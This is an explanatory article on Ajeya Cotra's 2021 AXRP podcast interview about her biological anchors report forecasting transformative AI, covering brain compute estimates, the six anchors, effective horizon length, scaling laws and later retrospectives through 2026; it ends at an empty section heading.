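# Ajeya Cotra's 2021 AXRP interview on forecasting transformative AI from biological anchors

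## The interview, the report and the question they ask

*Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors* is a draft report in which Ajeya Cotra tries to predict when AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did will arrive. She uses the human brain, and the evolution that produced it, to estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI, and then estimates when somebody could pay for it. Cotra was then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose causes include reducing risks from AI. In 2021 she discussed the report with Daniel Filan on episode 7.5 of the AI X-risk Research Podcast (AXRP), which he hosts ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). AXRP (2021) published the episode on 28 May as a transcript only, because of a problem with the recording.

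The report runs to more than 200 pages. Cotra did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020, just after the release of the language model GPT-3, according to her *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022). She posted the draft on the forum LessWrong in September 2020. In the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), she asked readers not to spread the report's key charts on Facebook or Twitter, because many of the numbers were still changing and the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

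Eight months later, Filan asked Cotra when she would finish the report, and she didn't know. Making it Open Philanthropy's official position would have required more changes and consulting more people, and she was burned out and wanted to move on. Some people she respected also worried that a polished version might attract attention in the technology industry and encourage more investment in making AI more capable, though she was not fully convinced.

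### What counts as transformative

Cotra measures "as much impact as the industrial revolution" by economic growth, which would have to become ten times faster. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3% a year. With transformative AI, it would double every two and a half years, or grow about 32% a year.

The term "transformative AI" is older than the report. Holden Karnofsky (2016) introduced it for Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he made the same comparison to past revolutions and listed systems that would probably qualify. One is AI that could do most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, unaided and at about the cost of employing people. Another is AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives a transition of this size.

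Cotra told Filan that she defined AI by its effects to avoid arguments about whether it would be one program or many, or whether it could have feelings. Filan worried that ignoring what the program looks like makes it unclear what you are forecasting. Cotra agreed that this was a drawback, but said that in practice she and her colleagues often pictured one deep-learning model, or a cluster of similar ones, automating enough tasks to speed up growth that much.

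Transformative AI has not arrived by the growth test. Elaine Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reports that in October the International Monetary Fund expected the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025. At 3.1% a year, the economy takes almost 23 years to double. IMF economists credit the AI boom with offsetting damage from expensive oil and gas, but that effect is very small compared with a tenfold acceleration.

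This test detects the transition late, though, because growth figures reflect what firms have already done with a technology. A model good enough to set off the transition could exist for some time before its effects appeared in world output. Karnofsky's list is based on what AI systems can do, so someone applying it might spot such a model sooner.

### The year someone can pay for it

Cotra forecasts when it will become affordable to train what she calls a transformative model, a single model that would bring about the transition if people ran many copies of it everywhere. She uses that date as a stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI in general. The model could be superhuman at some things and have gaps at others.

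A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step, and FLOP per second measures how fast a machine works. Training adjusts a neural network over a huge number of examples, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP this takes. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives a figure of about 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020.

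The report bases its forecast on computation rather than data or ideas. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains this choice in a 2022 guide to the report. It points out that many deep-learning methods had existed for decades and became competitive only once researchers had more computing power to run them. Computation also has a standard unit, which algorithms and data don't.

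The model then goes through these steps:

1. Estimate how much training compute a transformative model would need with the methods of 2020. Cotra gives a probability distribution, which she builds from six "biological anchors", quantities from biology such as the brain's computing speed. It spans about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).
2. Estimate how far algorithmic progress will have cut that requirement by a given year.
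3. Estimate how much computation a dollar will buy that year, as chips get cheaper.
4. Estimate the willingness to spend, meaning the most a developer would pay for one training run that year.
5. Read off the probability that the run is affordable by then.

In symbols, let C be the compute requirement with 2020 methods, A(t) the factor by which better algorithms have reduced it by year t, H(t) the number of FLOP per dollar, and W(t) the willingness to spend in dollars. A developer can afford the run when

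C / A(t) ≤ H(t) × W(t).

So the probability for year t is the share of Cotra's distribution for C that lies below A(t) × H(t) × W(t). Forecasters call that product effective compute: the raw training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. (Cotra in fact uses a different A for different anchors, which complicates the sum without changing its logic.)

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky considers a model ten times the size of the human brain, learning tasks where each attempt takes days, weeks or months of thinking. Training it in 2021 would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's total wealth. If spending on a single run eventually reaches a trillion dollars, better chips and algorithms would still have to make training a million times cheaper.

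Only C has a probability distribution in this scheme. Cotra produced it by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing many random values for the inputs, and then entered the result in a spreadsheet where algorithms, chip prices and spending each have one forecast value per year. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, thought this made the model overconfident, because those three quantities vary too. He seems right, since even a small error in a growth rate compounds every year, and the final probabilities don't show how unsure Cotra was about that rate.

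Cotra told Filan that the analysis is no use to anyone who rejects its underlying premise. She assumes that some amount of computation within the range the anchors cover would be enough for researchers, if they had it today, to work out how to train a transformative model within a few years. Someone who gives that premise a 10% chance can't use the model to get a probability above 10% for transformative AI by any date this century.

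Even someone who accepts the premise might expect transformative AI to arrive before or after the training run becomes affordable. It could come earlier if a set of specialised models, perhaps with a good deal of hand-written programming, transformed the economy before any single model could. Karnofsky adds that AI short of the threshold might earn enough money, or help researchers enough, to bring the big training run forward. Epoch AI calls the affordability date a "soft upper bound" because training one giant model is such a brute-force way to reach transformative AI. Cotra's main worry on the later side was that a developer might have the computation, and know what to do with it, but lack suitable data or environments for training the model.

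Filan asked whether these outside considerations added more uncertainty than the model already contained. Cotra thought they added less, because the model's own uncertainty already spanned 22 orders of magnitude. So far computation looks like a good choice of variable. Alexander concluded in 2026 that AI's improvement since 2020 had come from compute, and that technical advances had acted like a measurable multiplier on it.

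### Older forecasts from the brain

People had been forecasting AI from estimates of the brain's computing power for decades. Cotra associated this approach with the 1990s and with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Such forecasters used Moore's law, the long trend toward denser and cheaper chips, to project when a computer as powerful as the brain would be cheap, say $1,000 or $10,000. They expected that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do everything a person can, would probably appear at that point. Their dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030.

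Cotra thought this left out most of the computation needed. A computer that could run the brain's program is not much use until someone finds the program. In machine learning, finding it means training a model, which takes far more computation than running it. She described her report as the first thorough public treatment of that search. Karnofsky had noted the same gap in 2016, when he wrote that affordable computers might already match the brain's processing power and that this had very limited relevance to what AI would be able to do.

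She also hoped that estimating how much computation the search needs would change people's forecasts, which in her experience clustered at two extremes. Some people saw that brain-sized computers were already cheap and expected AGI any day. Others thought deep learning could never produce AGI and put it about 70 years off. If the search takes much more computation than running one brain, but not so much that it must wait many decades, then the years in between should get a good share of the probability.

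The earlier forecasters' dates look less wrong now than they did to Cotra in 2021. Alexander describes current opinion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, which overlaps with the decade she thought those forecasters had overrated. This does little to support their reasoning, though, because they tied AGI to the price of a single machine, and by 2021, according to Karnofsky, one training run could already cost millions of dollars.

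### Why not extrapolate from AI itself?

Filan asked Cotra why she used biology at all instead of extrapolating AI's progress from what it could do 50 years ago, 20 years ago and today.

Cotra calls this "subjective impressiveness" extrapolation, and her objection is that it's unclear what the vertical axis should measure. She had heard some people say that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs and so was a thousand years from finishing, and others say that it had solved vision, hearing, motor control and language, so combining them might take only a couple of years. Progress could also be measured by comparing AI to a series of animals, from bee to fish to bird to primate, or to a developing child. Each view implies a different date, and the people who hold one tend to be very sure of it.

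Filan suggested that if AI's own record leaves the timeline so uncertain, it may really be that uncertain, and biology only adds false precision. Cotra disagreed. She said she was torn between about 10 years and 80, not between one year and a thousand. She thought the biological estimates justified that narrower range because they replace an endlessly debatable axis with one that people can at least partly measure.

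Her objection was a good one in 2021, but it is much weaker now. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes "time horizons", meaning how long humans take to do the tasks that an AI completes half the time. Different forecasters now share this measure. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* bases its case on METR's graph, AI companies' revenue and jumps in capability. At METR, Thomas Kwa used a simple model to predict 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. Cotra now works at METR too. In 2026, only a month after predicting how fast software agents would improve, she admitted that she had underestimated their progress, according to AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*.

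A trend line still needs an endpoint, and METR's graph doesn't have one. Alexander cites the AI Futures team's guess that AI could start seriously improving itself at a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months, but warns that this might correspond to a quite different number on METR's scale. The biological anchors are strange, but they do include an endpoint, because the brain is known to be sufficient for human intelligence.

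Cotra also checked her answer against expert surveys, which average over many people's private scales for measuring AI progress. The best she knew of was Katja Grace's 2017 survey of a few hundred machine-learning researchers. She recalled its median as 2050 or 2060, close to her own, but small changes in the wording of the questions had changed the answers a lot. Karnofsky had also complained in 2016 that experts in such surveys were answering more or less off the cuff, so the agreement only weakly supports her estimate.

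Another check was to assume near-total ignorance. Cotra described someone who went into a cave in 1950, when AI research was getting started, and who knows only how much effort has gone into the field since and that it hasn't produced AGI yet. A colleague of hers had just published a report on what such a person should expect.

The last was economic history. Her colleague David Roodman had fitted a curve to 5,000 to 10,000 years of economic growth and found that the growth rate itself tends to rise, which makes a tenfold jump in growth seem less absurd than it does next to the past hundred years. Economists asked to forecast growth to 2100 mostly centred on about 2% a year, but nobody had prompted them with the longer history or with growth models in which machines can do all human tasks. Cotra used the cave and the long-run curve only as sanity checks. Roodman's work can show that history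 doesn't rule out explosive growth, but it doesn't show that such growth is coming.

### What the money depended on

Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether there was a believable case that transformative AI could arrive within 10 to 20 years, with a probability in the tens of percent. It did not need an exact date. In 2016, Karnofsky had put the chance within 20 years at 10% or more, which is where the year 2036 comes from. He said AI risk would probably have been a focus area even without that estimate, but with a lower priority. He also said he couldn't share most of his reasons because they came from many undocumented conversations.

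Cotra's report set out an argument for that belief that other people could inspect. Her median was about 2050, but the early years mattered more for this decision. When she posted the draft, she put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at roughly 15%, and the spreadsheet she had open during the interview gave about 20%. Both numbers are above the threshold and agree with what Open Philanthropy had been assuming before she started, so the report did more to justify the existing strategy than to change it.

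She thought the justification was worth having, partly because it could persuade people to join the work. The timeline also affected how specific the grants could be. If transformative AI is 10 to 20 years away, there is a fair chance that funders already know which institutions will build it and what kind of model they will use, so they can pay for research and advocacy aimed at those institutions and models.

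Filan asked what would have happened if she had found a plausible story for transformative AI in 40 to 80 years, but none for anything sooner. Cotra said Open Philanthropy would have talked much less about AI and cared more about projects that take a generation to show results, such as work with high-school students, long efforts to influence political parties, and broad education in rationality and effective altruism (the movement for doing good using evidence and careful reasoning). It would have been worth talking to people whose children might become AI researchers 25 or 30 years later, rather than to machine-learning researchers and their PhD students.

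## Estimating the computation needed from brains and evolution

Cotra told Filan that the most important number in her model is the computing speed of the human brain, because it affects all the anchors. She took it from a separate report that her colleague Joe Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy on how powerful a computer would need to be to run the brain's "software", if somebody had it, at human speed.

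### The brain in FLOP per second

The estimate starts from synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, takes from Carlsmith a figure of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each firing between 0.1 and 2 times a second. The central assumption is that each firing does the work of 1 to 10 FLOP. With 10^15 synapses, one firing a second and 1 FLOP per firing, the brain comes to

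10^15 × 1 × 1 = 10^15 FLOP per second.

The lowest value in every range gives 10^13, and the highest gives 2 × 10^16.

This leaves out whatever happens inside the neurons themselves. Cotra justifies the omission by pointing out that the brain has about a thousand synapses for every neuron. Even if something complicated happens in each neuron, it would have to take more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to dominate the total.

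Cotra acknowledged that many people find this too simple. The brain is impressive and mysterious, so they expect it to do a lot more computation that hasn't been recognized yet. Carlsmith examined many possible sources of this extra computation, talked to experts, and found most of them not very plausible. Cotra was happy to rely on his conclusions, but she expected other people's judgments to vary widely. An error in his estimate would also be magnified in the neural network anchors. If the brain is ten times faster than Carlsmith thought, the lifetime anchor goes up tenfold, but the neural network anchors go up about a hundredfold, because a larger model also needs more training data.

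A LessWrong post, *a review of the bio anchors report*, raises the separate problem that the brain may have some "special sauce" that an ordinary neural network lacks. The amount is a free parameter, and people who think there is a lot may be "basically unmoved" by Cotra's calculation. Carlsmith's figure can't resolve the question because it covers only the computation needed to run the brain's program, not the computation needed to find it.

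### Why the model is ten times larger

Cotra divided the brain estimate by 10 because a transformative model doesn't have to do everything a person can do. She then multiplied it by about 100 because the things people design tend to be less efficient than their natural equivalents. This gave her an estimate of 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times the brain estimate, for a transformative model if it had to be trained in 2020.

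Her main example was the camera. An eye has the equivalent of many more megapixels than a camera, takes up less space and needs fewer calories to make. Filan found this odd, since humans are much smarter than "random nature". Cotra replied that a tiny fraction of humanity had spent about a hundred years on cameras, while evolution had billions of years, and that cameras are catching up.

Solar panels turn sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves do but are far more expensive to manufacture. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra on the report, had briefly compared a range of technologies with their natural counterparts. He found that human designs were usually one to three orders of magnitude worse in energy consumption and three to five worse in manufacturing cost. So the size of the penalty depends a lot on which of these a neural network resembles, and nobody had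 measured that.

### The six anchors

Cotra used six approaches to get from the speed of a model to the computation needed to train it. Three of them, the neural network anchors, start with a model that runs at 10^16 FLOP per second and extrapolate from the training of existing networks. They differ only in effective horizon length, which is how long the model has to act before it gets a usable signal of success or failure. The medians below are for training with the methods of 2020.

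| Anchor | Idea | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes while growing from baby to adult, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Roughly brain-sized model, feedback after about half a minute | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Model as fast as the ones above, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
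| Neural network, medium horizon | Roughly brain-sized model, feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Roughly brain-sized model, feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | Above the evolution anchor | 10% |

The anchors' medians span 13 orders of magnitude. Each anchor also has a wide spread around its median, so the combined distribution spans about 22.

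**Lifetime.** Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second gets through

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

on the way to adulthood. That was only about ten times what Google DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. If researchers could write down a baby's learning algorithm, they might be able to train a transformative model for something like that amount.

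Cotra thought the raw sum was too low even for someone who accepts the idea behind it. Existing models needed far more experience than a person gets. Reading GPT-3's training text at human speed would take about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar had trained on the equivalent of 10,000, yet neither was close to transformative. She also thought that a lifetime of learning was more like manufacturing something than running it, and manufacturing is where human designs do worst. Babies may also start with some knowledge of faces, language or physics that researchers would have to supply. She put the median, "somewhat arbitrarily", three orders of magnitude above the raw sum, at 10^27. A further adjustment against cheap training runs, which I will call the market discount, raised it to 10^28.

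**Evolution.** Here Cotra assumed that a baby's learning algorithm is the hard part and that finding it would take as much computation as evolution used. She pictured the average ancestor as something like a nematode, a tiny worm with several thousand synapses, running at about 10^4 FLOP per second. With 10^21 of these alive at any time, their nervous systems together perform 10^25 FLOP per second. About 10^16 seconds have passed since the first neurons, which makes 10^41 FLOP in total. (Alexander's 2026 retrospective gives 10^45 for this anchor, but the report has 10^41.)

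Worms do most of the computing on these assumptions, so the estimate depends mainly on them. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP per second would perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, slightly less than the worms. Cotra could see ways to do better than evolution, which used far larger populations than an efficient search would need and often got noisy feedback about which animals were fitter. But she left the median unchanged, partly because she had spent the least time on this anchor and partly because some researchers would say that even evolution's computation was not enough.

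**Genome.** The human genome holds about 750 million bytes. Evolution searched over genomes, which are tiny compared with the brains they produce, so perhaps researchers could also search for something small, using the much more efficient methods of machine learning. The genome anchor needs only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while a neural network of the usual design running at 10^16 FLOP per second would have about 3 × 10^14.

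Cotra tested this idea by applying it to mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. If the genome were the right guide, training a model with a tenth of a mouse's brainpower to pick up new video games as people do would have cost about $2.25 million. She estimated that doing this with an ordinary network would have cost about $200 million. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn new skills quickly, which she took as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

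Filan noticed that the lifetime and evolution anchors resemble the two sides of an old debate in psychology about whether babies start as blank slates or with a lot of built-in knowledge. He wondered whether that research could help set the weights on the two anchors. Cotra had deliberately stayed out of the debate because she expected it to be messy. She also pointed out that people might learn nearly everything they know from experience, but with a learning algorithm that took evolution a very long time to find. In that case, psychologists could be right to call the mind a blank slate even though the lifetime anchor was far too low.

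### Choosing the weights

Cotra called the weights the "most subjective and fraught part" of the exercise. Most of her critics accepted her calculations of the anchors but disagreed about which to believe. Some thought the amount of computation in the lifetime anchor would be enough, while others thought it would take at least as much as the evolution anchor.

Cotra gave less weight to the lifetime and genome anchors because they looked too different from existing machine learning. Models had always taken longer to learn a task than people do, and almost nobody was building networks with so few parameters for so much computation. The long-horizon anchor was her "naive" default because it assumes no shortcuts. She put an 80% probability on that much computation or less being enough, and assigned most of that 80% to the anchors that require less, because she thought researchers would probably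 find some shortcuts.

Cotra based her 10% for "none of these" on a comparison with AlphaStar, whose whole training run used less computation than evolution used in one second. If AI needed as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Cotra thought 25% would also be defensible, but she couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%.

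Cotra had begun with equal weights and found that the result "didn't look super duper different". Filan asked whether that was also true of the early years, which mattered most to Open Philanthropy. The probability of transformative AI within 30 years was similar, but the probabilities for five and ten years were quite different. The choice of weights therefore affects her short-term forecast much more than her median.

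### The discount for cheap training runs

Cotra separately applied a market discount to low estimates of training computation, because she thought somebody would almost certainly have trained a transformative model already if it had cost only $1 million. She had no strong view either way on whether this would have happened at a cost of $30 billion. In the report, she gives no probability to anything below 10^23 FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, and steadily weakens the discount until it disappears at 10^27. The discount removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and barely changed the others.

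People who expected transformative AI within about five years objected that Cotra was ruling out their view in advance. She admitted that she "sort of" was, though not absolutely. I think they had a point, because a company will only pay for a huge training run if it believes the run will work. The absence of such a run may therefore be better evidence of what companies believed in 2020 than of what was possible.

 

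Cotra also argued that if a transformative model were that cheap, weaker versions should already have been making a lot of money, and in 2020 AI wasn't adding nearly enough economic value for that. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to gamble. She guessed that someone who rejected both arguments and expected AI to arrive suddenly would get dates at least five years earlier, and perhaps ten.

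Developers have since gone well past the raw lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP. GPT-3 used 10^23 FLOP, and at the 3.6-fold yearly growth in computation that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports, developers would pass 10^24 in about two years. Economic growth has not jumped tenfold so far. This counts against the hope that machines would learn as efficiently as children, and it supports Cotra's decision to give the lifetime anchor less weight.

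It doesn't show that Carlsmith overestimated or underestimated the brain's computation, because inefficient training methods would produce the same result. It also doesn't refute the adjusted lifetime anchor, whose median is ten thousand times higher than the raw sum. Any comparison of recent training runs with that median has to use effective compute.

### Could someone have done the same sum in 1960?

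Filan asked how much the quality of 2020's algorithms had affected the estimate. If the algorithms had little effect, someone repeating the exercise in 2050 might get the same requirement, even though 30 years of better algorithms should have lowered it.

Cotra agreed that the method is "kind of timeless". Apart from some neuroscience, the argument for the brain's speed was available from about 1950, and theorists had long suspected that the data needed to train a model grows roughly in line with its size. A forecaster in 1960 could therefore have reached the same figure as Cotra, but as the requirement for 1960. Allowing for progress over the next 60 years, that forecaster would have expected the 2020 requirement to be one to three orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's, so at least one of the two estimates must be wrong.

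Cotra replied that her comparison with nature used current technology, and that the best cameras of 1960 would have compared less well with the eye than today's do. She also said she had made the range of possible model sizes wide enough that shifting it by ten years' worth of algorithmic progress didn't change much.

In 2026 David Schneider-Joseph made a similar criticism in a comment on Alexander's retrospective. He noted that Cotra had compared dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and had looked at the energy efficiency of a computer chip. He argued that most of these had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Alexander quoted him in *Open Thread 422* and asked, "did we all just miss this?", but Filan had already raised a similar point.

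Cotra's reply about cameras doesn't answer this criticism. Cameras have improved since 1960, but learning algorithms could have improved much faster or slower.

Her reply about the wide range works only if algorithms improve slowly. She told Filan that ten years of progress might move the model from ten times the brain's speed to about three times, which is half an order of magnitude. Her range extended about three orders of magnitude in each direction, so it easily covered that change. But the retrospective reports that algorithms have been getting three times more efficient every year, a rate that cuts training compute by almost five orders of magnitude in ten years. Since training compute grows roughly with the square of model size, this is like shrinking the model by about two and a half orders of magnitude, which is most of the range in that direction, and twenty years of such progress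 would go far beyond it.

One of Cotra's checks does depend on the date, because a forecaster in 2000 would have had different models to compare with animals. Her framework implied that the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, and she thought this was not obviously wrong. But she had objected when other people used such loose comparisons to forecast AI. The comparison is too loose to fix the starting point very precisely, so Schneider-Joseph's criticism mostly stands.

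### Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and the 2026 exchange

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first people to warn about advanced AI, rejected the whole method in 2021. He didn't trust the anchors, because an AI could use computation in a completely different way from a brain, let alone from evolution. He also expected somebody to find a better approach before the big training run became affordable, which would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander compares this to aeroplanes, which people could build in 1920 but not in 1900. Yudkowsky added that forecasts of this type tend to give a date about 30 years away, as Cotra's did.

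Alexander discussed the dispute in an earlier essay, *Biological Anchors*, whose subtitle calls the method "A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work". Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky that the method is meant to put bounds on the date, not pinpoint it. On this reading, a new approach to AI is no problem for the method, because if brute force would be enough by some year, a cleverer approach can only make transformative AI arrive sooner.

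Karnofsky's reply fits much of what Cotra told Filan. Her premise required no new discoveries, and she said breakthroughs were a reason her estimate might be too conservative. But she also told him that the median was the output she was most confident in, and a median is a stronger claim than a bound. Karnofsky's reply is a much better defense of the claim that transformative AI is likely this century than of the 2050 estimate.

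Looking back in 2026, Alexander sided with Yudkowsky on the dates and with Cotra on most of the reasoning. No new approach had replaced deep learning. The main novelty was test-time compute, which means letting a model compute more while it answers a question. Alexander thought this was too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky had predicted. He attributed most of the error to the rate of algorithmic progress, and noted that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the forecast.

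Yudkowsky replied that test-time compute, together with training models by trial and error on their own reasoning, was exactly what he had meant. He said he had avoided spelling this out in 2021 because he didn't want to draw attention to it. He also pointed out that his original argument allowed for modest improvements within deep learning and didn't require a replacement for it. Alexander said he had understood Yudkowsky to mean something bigger, and edited his post slightly.

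Yudkowsky's text supports him on that last point, but it is harder to credit him with predicting a particular technique that he chose not to name. The anchors are still untested, because nobody will know how much computation a transformative model needs until somebody has trained one.

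## Effective horizon length and the cost of training

Cotra thought the effective horizon length was the most important number in her model after the brain's computing speed. Neural networks learn from data points, and larger networks need more of them, but what counts as one data point depends on the task. She gave Filan four examples of how long feedback can take. A language model predicts the next word and gets feedback immediately. A model playing StarCraft gets feedback after ten minutes, when it has won or lost. Someone spends an hour on a hard mathematics problem before checking the answer in the back of the textbook. An animal lives for years before it is clear whether it reproduced.

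Each of these is one data point, and the model has to run the whole time to produce it. A data point that takes a year therefore requires about thirty million times as much computation as one that takes a second.

The written report gives a more technical definition, which AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes. Effective horizon length is how much data a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given confidence whether a small change has made it better or worse. It is measured in "subjective seconds", each a second of experience for a model running at human speed.

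### Why noise is a separate problem

Training improves a network in small steps, and each step follows an estimate, called the gradient, of which direction is better. Researchers had already measured the randomness in this estimate, and Filan thought effective horizon length sounded a lot like it.

Cotra agreed that unreliable feedback and delayed feedback were related, but she wanted to keep them separate. Suppose a model is learning to label photographs, and a coin toss decides whether it finds out if a guess was right. It will need more photographs, but it can process them all at once because no guess depends on another. Now suppose a robot has to walk to the kitchen, make a pot of coffee and pour a cup. The feedback at the end may be perfectly reliable, but running more robots in parallel won't make it come sooner. The designer can only shorten the wait by rewarding steps along the way.

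Machine-learning researchers tend to call both problems noise. The report's definition also mixes them, because Cotra lists random consequences among the causes of a long horizon.

Filan asked why Cotra distinguished noise from long horizons, since both increase the total computation and she only wanted that total. She answered that she trusted existing models as a guide to noise but not to horizons, because horizons were growing. In 2015, the settings researchers used for Atari games implied a horizon of 7 seconds. By 2020, the horizon for the more complex games Dota and StarCraft was 5 to 10 minutes. (Her report gives only about two minutes for OpenAI's Dota program.) She expected harder and more realistic tasks to continue the trend, so simply extrapolating from current training runs would underestimate the computation needed.

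Long horizons also limit how quickly a training run can finish. Filan pointed out that a run of 10^30 FLOP would take about 10^5 days on a computer doing 10^20 FLOP per second. Cotra replied that developers can often process 100,000 data points at a time, so 100 million would need only 1,000 sequential steps. But if each data point lasts a year, those steps add up to 1,000 years of experience, and the model would have to run 1,000 times faster than a person to finish in one year. She was unsure whether this would work for the longest horizons.

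### The formula

Cotra estimates the computation for the neural network anchors as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the model's speed, about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, and H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. P is the number of parameters. K and α determine the number of data points a model of that size needs, which is K × P^α.

To estimate the parameter count, P, Cotra noted that ordinary networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input they process. She assumed that a model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

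In a worked example, Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With those values the model needs

1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14 data points,

or about two per parameter. The cost then depends on the horizon:

| Effective horizon length | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| One second | 6.5 × 10^30 |
| One hour | 2.3 × 10^34 |
| One year | 2 × 10^38 |

Cotra called the effective horizon length (H) her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Her short-horizon anchor covers 1 to 1,000 seconds, the medium one covers 1,000 seconds to about 12 days, and the long one covers about 12 days to 32 years. Within each range, she treats every factor of ten as equally likely.

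Her published medians are lower than the results of this arithmetic. At 32 seconds, the middle of the short range, the formula gives 2 × 10^32 FLOP, which is 20 times her median of 10^31 for that anchor. For a one-year horizon, the gap is only a factor of two. Her figures come from a simulation that varies all the inputs, so they needn't match the formula exactly.

### How good are the scaling laws?

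Cotra based her central estimate of how data needs grow mainly on Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper on scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's performance changes with its size, data and computation. The paper covered language models with 100,000 to one billion parameters. GPT-3 then extended the trend to 175 billion, and another paper found similar behavior in models that handle both images and text. Cotra told Filan that the trend had held up about as well as she could have hoped, but that only a year had passed and the models were all quite similar. The transformative model she envisioned would also be about 1,700 times larger than GPT-3.

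In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the formula. They found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. To make the best use of additional computation, developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion, with roughly 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Their model Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's earlier Gopher and performed better with the same amount of computation.

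This makes α equal to 1. If the transformative model must still have 3 × 10^14 parameters, it needs about nine times as much data as Cotra's formula gives, and so nine times the computation. But the Chinchilla paper also showed that developers could get the same performance from a smaller model with less computation, which lowers the estimate. Either effect is small compared with the difference between assuming an effective horizon length of an hour and assuming one of a year.

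Cotra told Filan that the most valuable research for forecasting would be to study effective horizon length directly, because nobody had. Jacob Hilton, Jie Tang and John Schulman did this in their 2023 paper *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards.) They varied the horizon in a toy task built from images of handwritten digits. A longer horizon mostly changed the coefficient in their scaling law rather than the exponent. That fits Cotra's formula, where H multiplies the cost without changing α. However, a toy task can't show whether the pattern holds for horizons of months or years.

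### Why a transformative model might need long horizons

Cotra guessed that models trained on short horizons could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable labor people do, including customer service, booking appointments and routine coding. For code, she suggested rewarding a model when its programs ran without errors and passed tests. Developers later did something very similar. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning for the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

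Cotra expected that a transformative model would have to learn new skills on the job about as efficiently as a person. The standard training method, which needed a great deal of practice to produce AlphaStar, is nowhere near that efficient. She doubted that researchers could write a much better learning method by hand. Instead, she thought they would probably use the slow standard method to find a model that had its own fast way of learning, an approach called meta-learning.

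Evolution seems to have selected animals for their ability to learn new skills, over generations that lasted months or years. To find out which of two models learns new skills better, a developer might have to watch both of them learn for a similar length of time. This was Cotra's main reason for taking long horizons seriously.

Real training would mix short and long tasks, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. If 1% of the data points take a year and the rest take almost no time, the average is more than three and a half days. Cotra also tried a model in which a fraction q of the data goes to one-second tasks, the same fraction of what remains goes to ten-second tasks, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes when q is 0.8 and 4.4 years when q is 0.2. Nobody knew what q should be, and Cotra said that different intuitions about such mixtures seemed to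 cause much of the disagreement about timelines.

Cotra listed several ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward behavior that is likely to pay off later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing their teeth. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and string them together. Some skills also carry over from short problems to long ones. For example, a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can add numbers longer than any it has seen.

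Cotra expected these techniques to take years to develop, so horizons of a few minutes were more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. She acknowledged that a more accurate model would make short horizons more likely over time. Leaving this out of her model probably made her forecast dates later.

### The Baba Is You test

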